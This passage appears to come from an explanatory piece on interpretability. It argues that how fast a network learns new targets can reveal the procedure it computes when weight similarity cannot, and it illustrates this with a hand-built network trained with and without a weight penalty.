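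All the networks had the same new targets and training procedure, so the difference in learning speed must come from their weights, but cosine similarity doesn't measure the property responsible. Two networks can be equally far from a third in weight space and still respond differently to further training.

Morrison and colleagues leave open whether learning speed reveals a network's "algorithm". They built a tiny network by hand so that its parts clearly double the input and then add 2. With ordinary gradient descent, it learned $4x + 2$ faster than $4x + 4$, as expected. When they added a penalty for differences between its weights, the same network learned $4x + 4$ faster, so by this test it used the other procedure. The starting weights were identical in both cases, so comparing them could not have distinguished the two.
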